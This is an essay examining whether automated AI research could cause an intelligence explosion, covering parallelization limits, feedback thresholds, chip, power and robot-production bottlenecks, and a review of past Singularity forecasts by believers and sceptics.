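More copies of an AI researcher cannot always shorten the work. In the growth equation, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion whether the workforce has a thousand members or a billion. The equation therefore implies that a large enough team could double the efficiency of any technology in ten minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible because, however many engineers worked on a robot factory, they would still have to find, make and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

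AI research has sequential steps too. A training run is partly a chain of calculations that depend on earlier results. Extra chips can run more chains side by side, but each chain takes just as long unless the chips get faster or someone finds a better method.

A million AI researchers are useful only if they divide up the work, pursue different ideas and learn from one another's results. Copies of one model tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. But copies can share code and experimental records instantly, and a new copy doesn't need years of education. Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but not to remove the limit on that number.

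Better tools for dividing and combining work can raise that limit, and the effect on an explosion depends on how quickly they improve:

- If they keep up with the growing number of researchers, the usual forecast is unchanged.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but cannot make it rise indefinitely.

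Hardly anyone has studied which case applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Until someone does this on a large scale, a value of λ estimated from thousands of people is weak evidence about a workforce of millions of machines.

### The 15 per cent threshold

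Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps its developers enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure a model's capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

They estimate that, in past models, each extra point on the index has required roughly 15 per cent more training computing or an equal gain in software efficiency. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing that companies devote to research, so a 15 per cent gain in efficiency has required about 15 per cent more research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

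Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold increase over the same 16 points.

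The true average is probably lower than 9 per cent. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and labour is only one input to research, so making researchers four times as productive does not make research four times as fast. The survey also concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a separate survey by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The same calculation gives only 2 to 4 per cent for each point.

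But an average over more than a year does not show the trend. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The threshold would also rise above 15 per cent per point of capability if companies now have to increase their research effort faster than before to get the same growth in efficiency.

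### Narrow and broad capabilities

An explosion in AI research need not spread to everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve its own algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and the feedback loop requires only the narrow ones.

Developers can train models most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, programming and much AI research. AI could therefore become extraordinarily good at cutting training costs without getting much better at managing a hospital. Progress on checkable tasks might accelerate by itself while the need for real-world data slowed progress elsewhere. That would satisfy the feedback claim in the Singularity prediction but not the transformation claim. Narrow progress could also spread to other tasks, for example if an AI system working on benchmarks discovered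 how to make models learn new jobs from very few examples.

AI research itself may advance just as unevenly, because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI cannot improve limit it, as in Amdahl's law.

Tadepalli also separates two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency, but defines capability differently, as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much of that work AI can do with a given amount of computing. The usual growth equation treats all researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year students would outperform a leading AI scientist. Tadepalli avoids this implication by dividing research into tasks, some of which only people can do.

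In this model, neither kind of progress can replace the other. If AI becomes cheaper to run but learns no new tasks, research is limited by how fast people can do the remaining tasks. Under Tadepalli's main assumptions, AI that did half the tasks at no cost would raise research effort at most sixfold, even if every human researcher moved to the other half. If AI learns new tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

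Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that drew their inputs from ranges based on published evidence. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to estimate that probability.

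The more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80 per cent of simulations. It is also harder to measure, as estimates of the yearly gain in Tadepalli's sources range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion. However, the model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so a shortage of that computing could still prevent an explosion in the simulations that produced one.

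### Figures from inside the laboratories

The companies' own figures show AI taking over research work very quickly. The shares of Anthropic's code written by AI and of its work completed by AI have risen, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of the company's human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025.

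At OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, which suggests that researchers find the agents very useful. But this figure, like Anthropic's count of code, measures activity rather than research progress. Eight times as much code may contain much less than eight times as many good ideas, and OpenAI's share may have started close to zero.

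METR measures what AI systems can do without help. Its time horizon for a model is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Tadepalli reports that the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023. Chan and colleagues estimate that it has doubled about every three months since 2024, and tentatively project that it will reach several months by the middle of 2028 if that trend continues.

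A time horizon doesn't measure how many copies of a model a company can afford to run, or how much computing the copies' experiments need. It also covers a fairly narrow range of software and research tasks. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. If that time became infinite, the machine would be perfectly reliable at its existing job, but it might still be unable to learn a different one or have an original idea.

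None of these figures directly measures *A*, the software efficiency that the feedback loop has to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast *A* grows, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord would add generation times. With those numbers, outsiders could look for the bottleneck. If AI's share of the work kept rising but software efficiency still only tripled each year, something such as scarce experiments, long training runs or harder ideas would have to be cancelling out the extra labour.

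## Could AI build the chips, power and machines it lacks?

A shortage of computing power for experiments holds AI research back only until somebody makes more chips, and AI could help make them. People who argue that scarce resources will limit technological progress usually treat the supply of chips, electricity and machinery as fixed. Those who expect a singularity reply that people make all of these things, so a sufficiently capable AI could make more of them.

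"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, describes two hardware feedback loops in addition to the software one. In the first, AI designs better chips, and in the second, it helps produce more of them. "The Industrial Explosion" (2025), by Hadshar and Davidson, describes a broader loop in which robots and factories make more robots and factories. Better chip designs would have the earliest effect, because existing factories can make them. New chip factories take years to build, and a robot economy needs capable robots first.

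### Better chips from the same factories

Google already uses AI in chip design. Its AlphaChip program arranges components on the company's AI chips, and AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests code, found a small simplification in one of the chips' circuits. These chips then train and run the next AI models.

An AI system that could do all of a chip designer's work would still have to wait for the factory. A wafer of advanced chips takes roughly three months to go through hundreds of processing steps. Designers normally test a first batch before ordering large numbers, so a new chip would need two passes, or about six months, even if designing it took no time. If a new generation of chips now takes two years, instant design would speed it up at most fourfold. Most hardware improvements also require years of manufacturing and construction, which is one reason Chan and colleagues concentrate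 on software.

"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" estimates that better software, better chips and more chips could together increase effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching physical limits. Even 20 orders of magnitude would take 66 doublings, or nearly 40 years at one doubling every seven months. The estimate is very rough, but it would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for those limits to matter in the next decade.

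### Two weak loops can make a strong one

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research helps the others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising, if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop does so alone.

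As a simplified example, suppose that each 1 per cent rise in research effort improves AI software by 0.7 per cent. With a fixed stock of chips, the software loop would die out because 0.7 is less than 1. Now suppose AI also does a tenth of the work in chip research, so a 1 per cent larger AI workforce raises the effort on chips by about 0.1 per cent. Historically, each 1 per cent of extra effort went with roughly a 5 per cent gain in transistors per chip, so chips improve by about 0.5 per cent. Better software and better chips both allow more AI researchers to run on the same budget, so the two returns add up to 1.2. This is more than 1, so the combined loop accelerates.

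This makes chip research unusually important. In the model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. Automating 13 per cent of workers' tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth in the model. In one simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

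These thresholds are low partly because the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, so tasks that only people can do never cap growth. With the lower elasticity that Jones and Tonetti assume, AI workers crowd into the tasks they can already do, and the acceleration fades. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but find that growth can still be explosive if AI learns new tasks fast enough, because the surplus AI workers can then move to those tasks.

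The speed needed depends on which tasks take longest to automate and how much they slow the rest. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on either. The six-year simulation leaves out the bottlenecks. An economy just past the threshold could also take many decades to explode, so the 13 per cent figure is a poor guide to timing.

### Chip plants, data centres and the grid

The loop through chip production has already started in a financial sense. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips, even if AI has hardly changed the wider economy. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

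That pace gets harder to keep up every year. The chips added in a year amount to 2.3 times the stock at the start of that year, and each year's addition has to be 3.3 times as large as the last. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts global data-centre investment at $565 billion in 2025 and expects another $4 trillion by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Spread over five years, that is $800 billion a year, about 1.4 times the 2025 level. Unless chips become much cheaper, the seven-month doubling will have to slow down.

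Construction times vary widely. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started production there in late 2024. The plant depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and ASML ships only a few dozen of its most advanced type each year. Data centres can go up much faster. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI got 100,000 chips running in Memphis in 122 days by moving into an empty factory and bringing in portable gas turbines.

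Most developers want a connection to the grid, and getting one is often the longest wait. American power plants completed in 2023 typically began operating about five years after requesting a connection. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports that renewable power plants take one to five years to build, about as long as some very large data centres, but transmission lines can take three to five times longer. Electricity can therefore go to waste while customers wait for it. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) describes record queues that threaten to hold back supply even where generating capacity exists.

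In November 2026 the IEA identified further shortages of advanced chip packaging (joining processors and memory into one unit), memory chips and power equipment. It expects these shortages to last for years and has lowered its forecast of data centres' electricity use because of them. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now supply at their peak, and the agency expects some will never be built.

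Yet capacity at 93 large AI sites that the same agency tracks rose tenfold in 24 months, reaching 17 gigawatts in September 2026 despite the queues. Developers with enough money got around the queues, for example by generating power on site with jet engines, but then ran into a shortage of turbine blades. Such bottlenecks slow everyone down but don't fix the industry's final size. The 93 sites should reach about 50 gigawatts when finished, roughly triple their September 2026 capacity, and developers may start others in the meantime.

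### Robots that build robots

People still have to build chips and power stations. If robots could do that work, the economy could make its own workers, including the robots that build more robots. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* argues that the case for such a feedback loop is stronger in industry than in software. One reason is that a second factory can be a copy of the first, whereas a better algorithm requires a new idea, and ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

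The best-documented estimate of the speed comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, together with the machines and buildings each one holds. Binder then assumes that robots and AI replace all labour, and adds their cost. A method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together while supplying what the others need. With 2017 production methods and no new inventions, output doubles roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years.

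Suppose $100 million worth of mines, factories, power stations and robots can produce another $100 million worth in a year, after repairs. If their owners reinvest everything, the stock doubles in a year. If they reinvest half and people consume the rest, the stock grows by 50 per cent a year and doubles in about 20 months, matching Binder's figure for that case. Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Building more factories would be of little use without more workers to run them.

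Hadshar and Davidson also estimate about a year for robot factories that use present-day physical technology. These factories are the second of three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the third, machines that build things atom by atom might copy themselves within days or weeks.

Small differences in doubling time have large effects. The research firm Omdia estimates that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If these were the whole stock, a thousandfold increase would take ten doublings (2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024) and bring the number to about 13 million, roughly one for every factory worker in the United States.

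| Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold increase | Basis for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | Binder's upper range, for an economy that gives up fossil fuels |
| 1 year | 10 years | Binder, and Hadshar and Davidson, with present technology |
| 7 months | Just under 6 years | AI computing power since 2022 |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | Illustration only |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | Forethought's case for very advanced machines |

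Hadshar and Davidson base the fastest figures on experience curves and on biology. On an experience curve, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. Suppose the time robots need to copy themselves starts at one year and similarly falls by 20 per cent with each doubling. Ten doublings then take about four and a half years, and the eleventh takes 39 days. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double in about two days, so fast copying is physically possible. But duckweed copies only itself, from water, air and sunlight, while a robot economy has to copy its chip plants as well. Experience curves also describe costs rather than copying times, and nobody knows whether they would hold through so many doublings.

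The forecast of a tenfold rise with human workers looks optimistic compared with the best precedent. During the Second World War, the United States increased its military aircraft production sixteenfold, from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, but its total industrial output only a little more than doubled. Production of one good can grow very fast by taking workers, metal and machine tools from other industries. Robot production might also grow this way at first, then slow down once it had absorbed whatever other industries could spare.

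Binder's own account of the first years is consistent with this. Investors would outbid one another for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

All this assumes AI that can do every remote job at a competitive cost, and Binder does not think today's systems are close. The argument is that such an AI could also operate machines, because some remote jobs demand real-time control and spatial reasoning. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, which shows that machinery can do skilled work under competent control. Robot prices have also fallen, and the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.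 A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. One that worked at half a person's speed for 12 hours a day would need about six months, which most factory owners would consider an excellent investment.

The robots' abilities are much less impressive than their prices. They can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots from the company Figure spent about 11 months loading metal parts for welding. In 2025, the Norwegian-American company 1X took orders for a $20,000 household robot. Owners can let a company employee steer it through chores it has not learned. AI systems can solve open problems in mathematics but cannot yet reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, so intellectual ability evidently does not automatically bring dexterity. Binder could answer that an AI with such a gap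 cannot yet do every remote job either. That is fair, but it means the industrial loop may start years after AI has transformed mathematics and programming.

Some physical tasks may also remain hard to automate for a long time. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, assuming everyone freed from the other tasks moved to the remaining one. Jones and Tonetti, who assume that displaced workers stay idle, give a figure of only 3.6-fold for the same case. Retraining accountants to maintain high-voltage lines would be slow, so the actual figure is probably in between.

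A table of 402 industries also cannot show a shortage of one particular machine. ASML's most advanced lithography machines are a tiny part of the economy in dollars, so the calculation treats them as easy to make more of. But ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss, which has taken decades to learn how to make them. Capable robots could copy a steelworks long before they learned to make these mirrors.

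### Physics, money and consent

Physics limits an industrial explosion on Earth. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power. If they used a hundred times as much, from nuclear or fossil sources, the waste heat alone would warm the planet about as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in less than seven years. Sunlight offers more, but the Earth absorbs only about 6,000 times as much solar energy as people now use. Within about 13 years, growth at this speed would therefore have to end, move into space or use far less energy per product. Even so, an economy 50 times the size of today's would be an enormous change.

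Raw materials are a weaker limit. Binder points out that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would hardly slow growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time towards two years.

Most of the delays of 2025 and 2026 had little to do with physics. Concrete takes time to set and wafers take time to process, but a five-year wait for a grid connection comes mostly from studies, permits and arguments over who pays. Builders also make things more durable than a fast-growing economy would need. Forethought's interview with Binder covers why such an economy would prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure. If output doubles every year, a five-year-old factory produces only about 3 per cent as much as the capacity added since it was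 built, so there is little point in building it to last forty years.

Funding can disappear faster than the supply of any mineral. By the time the IEA published its outlook in November 2026, one fund that invests in AI infrastructure companies had lost more than 43 per cent of its value that year, Asianet Newsable reports. If investors lose confidence, construction could stop long before limits on grid power would stop it. Better AI would probably bring many of them back, since they would not have to wait long for a return on a robot that earns back its price in months.

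Law and public consent can also limit construction, because greater intelligence does not entitle anyone to build. Many residents blame data centres for higher electricity bills, though Tom's Hardware reports that the IEA's analysis does not yet show a clear relationship. A data centre that uses spare capacity and pays its share can lower other customers' bills, but bills may rise if everyone has to pay for new lines. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after protests about water and power. The decision delayed and changed the project but did not stop it. The developer then pursued it outside the city, with a cooling system that used less water.

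National governments can do more. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since 2022, and ASML has never been allowed to sell China its most advanced machines. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over three times the 120 gigawatts of all the world's data centres. So American developers largely have the chips they need but wait for power, while Chinese developers have the opposite problem. China may eventually build its own lithography machines, but export rules have already delayed it by years.

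Binder argues that no such restriction would hold forever, because an automated economy could develop almost anywhere and would make its owners very rich, and a country that refused one would fall behind a country that accepted. If output doubled every year, the country that started first would have four times the output after two years. This argument is strong for the long run, but weaker while some of the machines needed to make advanced chips have only one source, because a few governments acting together could block everyone else for a considerable time.

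If the robot economy doubles every year and regulation delays its start by three years, a thousandfold increase takes 13 years instead of ten. During those extra years the economy is only an eighth of the size it would have been, which matters a great deal to anyone waiting for a cure or preparing for a war. But the growth still comes, and only a lasting scarcity can prevent it, such as a ban that every capable country keeps or an essential task that machines never learn.

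The need for physical production also makes a takeoff in days or months unlikely outside software, unless machines that can copy themselves in a week already exist. Progress is more likely to be uneven. Software might improve quickly for a year, then stall for lack of chips to run experiments. When a new chip plant opened three years later, millions of AI researchers would be ready to use its output immediately.

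## How have the predictions of believers and sceptics turned out?

Some forecasts of the Singularity are now old enough to check. Calling the Singularity overrated could mean that people overestimate its probability, expect it too early, expect change to go too fast once it begins, or expect it to affect too much of life. A forecast can be wrong in just one of these ways. Someone who predicted in 1995 that online shopping would close every bookshop by 2000 was right about the direction of change but wrong about its date and breadth. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly separates believers' views about the direction of AI from their views about its speed and scale.

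### The believers' dates

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all gave dates.

| Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965): more likely than not, somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge (1993): people have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed, or nearly met |
| Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence arrives, with a later date a surprise | 2030 | Open |
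| Kurzweil (2005): displays in glasses and electronics in clothes replace separate computers | 2010 | Missed |
| Kurzweil (2005): software models human intelligence effectively | Mid-2020s | Partly met |
| Kurzweil (2005): a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open, but an easier version is met |
| Kurzweil (2005): the Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Vinge's forecast for 2023 could count as correct on a generous reading, because developers had most of the methods behind today's systems by then. But Vinge also predicted that the human era would end "shortly after", and it hasn't.

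In the Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute versions, and judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on a harder version, with two hours of questions for each candidate.

In the scenario that Kelly mocked in 2008, a superhuman AI solves protein folding within hours. AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most natural proteins by 2020, a quarter of a century before the date Kelly picked, though DeepMind spent years on it. General-purpose models can now design new proteins, and laboratories make them to order. But nobody has mixed such proteins to make a tiny machine that builds more advanced machines.

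Believers therefore overestimated how much intelligence protein folding required, since a specialized program did it long before any superhuman AI existed. They also underestimated how much work it takes to get from a correct protein shape to a working device, the mistake Kelly had most reason to mock.

### What AI could not do

Sceptics gave fewer dates than believers. Some claimed that AI could not do certain things, or would not do them for a very long time, and these claims have turned out badly.

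In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) guessed that human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away and doubted that the Singularity would come "before 2045, or even 2300". His main reason was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions about intelligence. He had also learned from mathematics that even the greatest experts can't tell how far they are from solving a hard problem.

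Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that powered flight still looked fifty years off or impossible when it was five years off. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Aaronson's point about mathematicians supports Yudkowsky, because someone who can't judge the distance to a goal has no grounds for saying it is millennia away. The 2300 deadline has not passed, but the guess behind it now looks far too long.

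Aaronson did better at predicting whether people could understand superhuman minds. He doubted that such minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time, so he thought people could still follow them in "extreme slow motion". That is a fair description of how a person would follow Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Reading its 17 million lines at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

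In "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves predicted that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near. Their reason was a "complexity brake": the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need for the next step. Walsh (2016) also cites this brake in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. The forecast runs to 2100 and remains open, but one of its premises has failed. Allen and Greaves thought programmers would first need a deep scientific understanding of human thought. The brake may well slow neuroscience, but AI developers avoided it by training large networks on enormous amounts of text, and they still can't fully explain how the resulting systems work.

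In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an essay from the mid-2010s, Naam argued that little work on "strong AI" was happening because nobody would pay for it. He thought nobody would want a car that might refuse to drive into certain neighbourhoods, for example. His argument was very wrong as a forecast of investment. However, Naam was mostly thinking of sentient machines, and he expected strong demand for an AI secretary that could carry out complex instructions without feeling anything. That resembles the agents people use in 2026, assuming they feel nothing. His mistake was to treat human-level ability and sentience as inseparable, when companies could pursue human-level ability without trying to create sentience.

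### What its abilities would not bring

Other sceptical claims were about the consequences of AI, and these have held up better so far. Kelly predicted that a superhuman AI would not immediately bring personal nanotechnology, brain upgrades or immortality, and that people would get other benefits they had not foreseen. His forecast is still open because there is no agreement that such an AI exists, but AI's successes in mathematics have brought none of the three. He also bet that Google would be the one to create a superhuman AI. Google is among the leading AI companies, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which existed when he wrote.

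In 2016 Walsh, an AI researcher, expected superhuman AI between 2046 and 2056, but without runaway growth. He thought one of the best arguments against such growth was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving oneself. He could point out that deep learning had become much better at recognizing speech but no better at inventing learning algorithms, and people had made every improvement to its algorithms.

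That is still true of speech recognition, but programming is different. Much AI research consists of programming, so a model that gets better at it also becomes more useful for building its successor. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent of research and development work done with only high-level supervision seems hard to reconcile with Walsh's picture. But the runaway growth he doubted has not appeared, and the mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, warns against treating recent results as evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

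Naam based a different argument against runaway growth on Intel, which already used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors then helped to design the next ones. This loop sustained Moore's law, but each doubling still took about the same time. Intel is good evidence that a feedback loop can run for decades without causing runaway growth, but weaker evidence about fully automated research, because better chips did not give Intel more engineers. Naam was still doubtful when he published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026. His forecast that there would be no sudden takeoff has held for more than a decade.

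François Chollet's 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" gives no dates. He argued that no human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own, so we should not expect a single AI to do so either. He wrote that civilizations design things by building on what many people have learned. But an AI company can run millions of copies of a model, all sharing notes and trained on most of what people have published, which is more like a civilization than a brain.

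Chollet also argued that self-improving systems, such as science, make roughly linear progress in practice, because bottlenecks and diminishing returns offset the gains. Whether that is true depends partly on how one measures progress.

### Thorstad's case

The philosopher David Thorstad made a more systematic case in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", first circulated as a working paper in 2022. He disputes the claim that the general intelligence of machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he gives five reasons for doubt: the burden of proof, the growing difficulty of finding ideas, bottlenecks, physical limits, and poor returns on better hardware.

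Thorstad thinks the claim that growth will keep accelerating is extraordinary, so people should give it a very low probability until they have very good evidence. A commenter on the summary answered that the world economy's growth has accelerated over the very long run, so further acceleration would not be extraordinary. Thorstad replied to a similar challenge that the growth has to last. For example, world population growth accelerated impressively after 1800 but did not cause the kind of break in history he was discussing. The long-run record is also too uncertain to be strong evidence by itself.

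*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI keeps growing at its present rate, it would bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Suppose AI now does a hundredth as much research thinking as people do, and that amount grows tenfold a year. AI would catch up with people in two years, and a year later the total would be about 11 times what people manage alone. This arithmetic is hard to fault if the trend continues, but the conclusion about technology also requires laboratories, chips and trials to keep up, so it still has a heavy burden of proof.

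Thorstad cites several physical limits, including rising energy use, the soaring cost of chip plants, and transistors only about ten atoms across. He also doubts that supply chains could quickly increase output a thousandfold. So far developers have got round these difficulties by buying more chips, though they will struggle to keep up the pace.

His most original argument is that better hardware brings diminishing returns. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on a chip rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

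However, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it, as Walsh pointed out about intelligence in general. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 60 points to a chess program's rating. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times the computing power, then add 600 rating points. Because ratings are logarithmic, the new program would score about 32 times as many points as the old one in games between them.

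Recent trends in AI have the same ambiguity. The supply of chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year and software efficiency about threefold, which together make roughly a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. At roughly 15 per cent per point, a tenfold increase buys about 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That looks like Thorstad's linear return. Over the same period, METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days, or grown about sevenfold a year, which is not far short of proportional. (The comparison is rough, since companies do not put all their chips into training one model.)

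Whether exponential growth in hardware produces only linear gains depends on the scale used to measure them. On either kind of scale, steady progress has required inputs that multiply every year. If the supply of chips grew more slowly, progress would probably slow too, unless AI improved its own software fast enough to compensate.

The same commenter argued that believers don't need a scale of intelligence. They would only have to show that a machine supplied a thousand times as much good research as a person, not that it was a thousand times smarter. This is the best reply to Thorstad, and it shifts the dispute to the returns to research effort, which people can at least try to measure.

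### What experts expect

Walsh wrote in 2016 that people outside mainstream AI had debated the Singularity more than people inside it. That has changed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, both signed the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Fifteen per cent of those invited took part in October 2023, and a random subset answered each question. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It then presented the argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI did "nearly all research and development", its improvements would speed up technology, including AI itself,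 and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". The question was "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

| What respondents judged | Median | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 299 |
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after high-level machine intelligence | 20% | 298 |
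| The same, 30 years after | 80% | 297 |
| AI vastly better than people 2 years after | 10% | 281 |
| The same, 30 years after | 60% | 282 |

The typical respondent thought a great acceleration was likely within a generation of human-level AI but unlikely within two years. The median estimates had hardly changed since 2016.

In the 2016 survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2061. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and to 2042 in the latest round, which ran in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. The latest results are based on 1,580 answers, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Respondents to the same survey gave a date of 2098 when asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task. The two questions are nearly equivalent but their answers are 56 years apart, so neither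 date is a precise forecast.

A more recent panel expects human-level AI a little later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that year, in which respondents forecast whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. The standard was a commercial system that beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. Experts also gave AI a 35 per cent chance of being about as important as electricity by 2040, a 24 per cent chance of rivalling agriculture and an 11 per cent chance of rivalling the rise of humans.

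Few forecasters have expected a fast loop of AI self-improvement soon. METR (2025) reports a small pilot survey in which eight experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent that progress in effective computing power would triple its pace by 2029. Ten superforecasters gave a median of 8 per cent. By contrast, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers, in which 26 per cent thought that AI could already improve itself recursively with little human help. More than half also thought human-level AI would take a fundamental breakthrough. In November, Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

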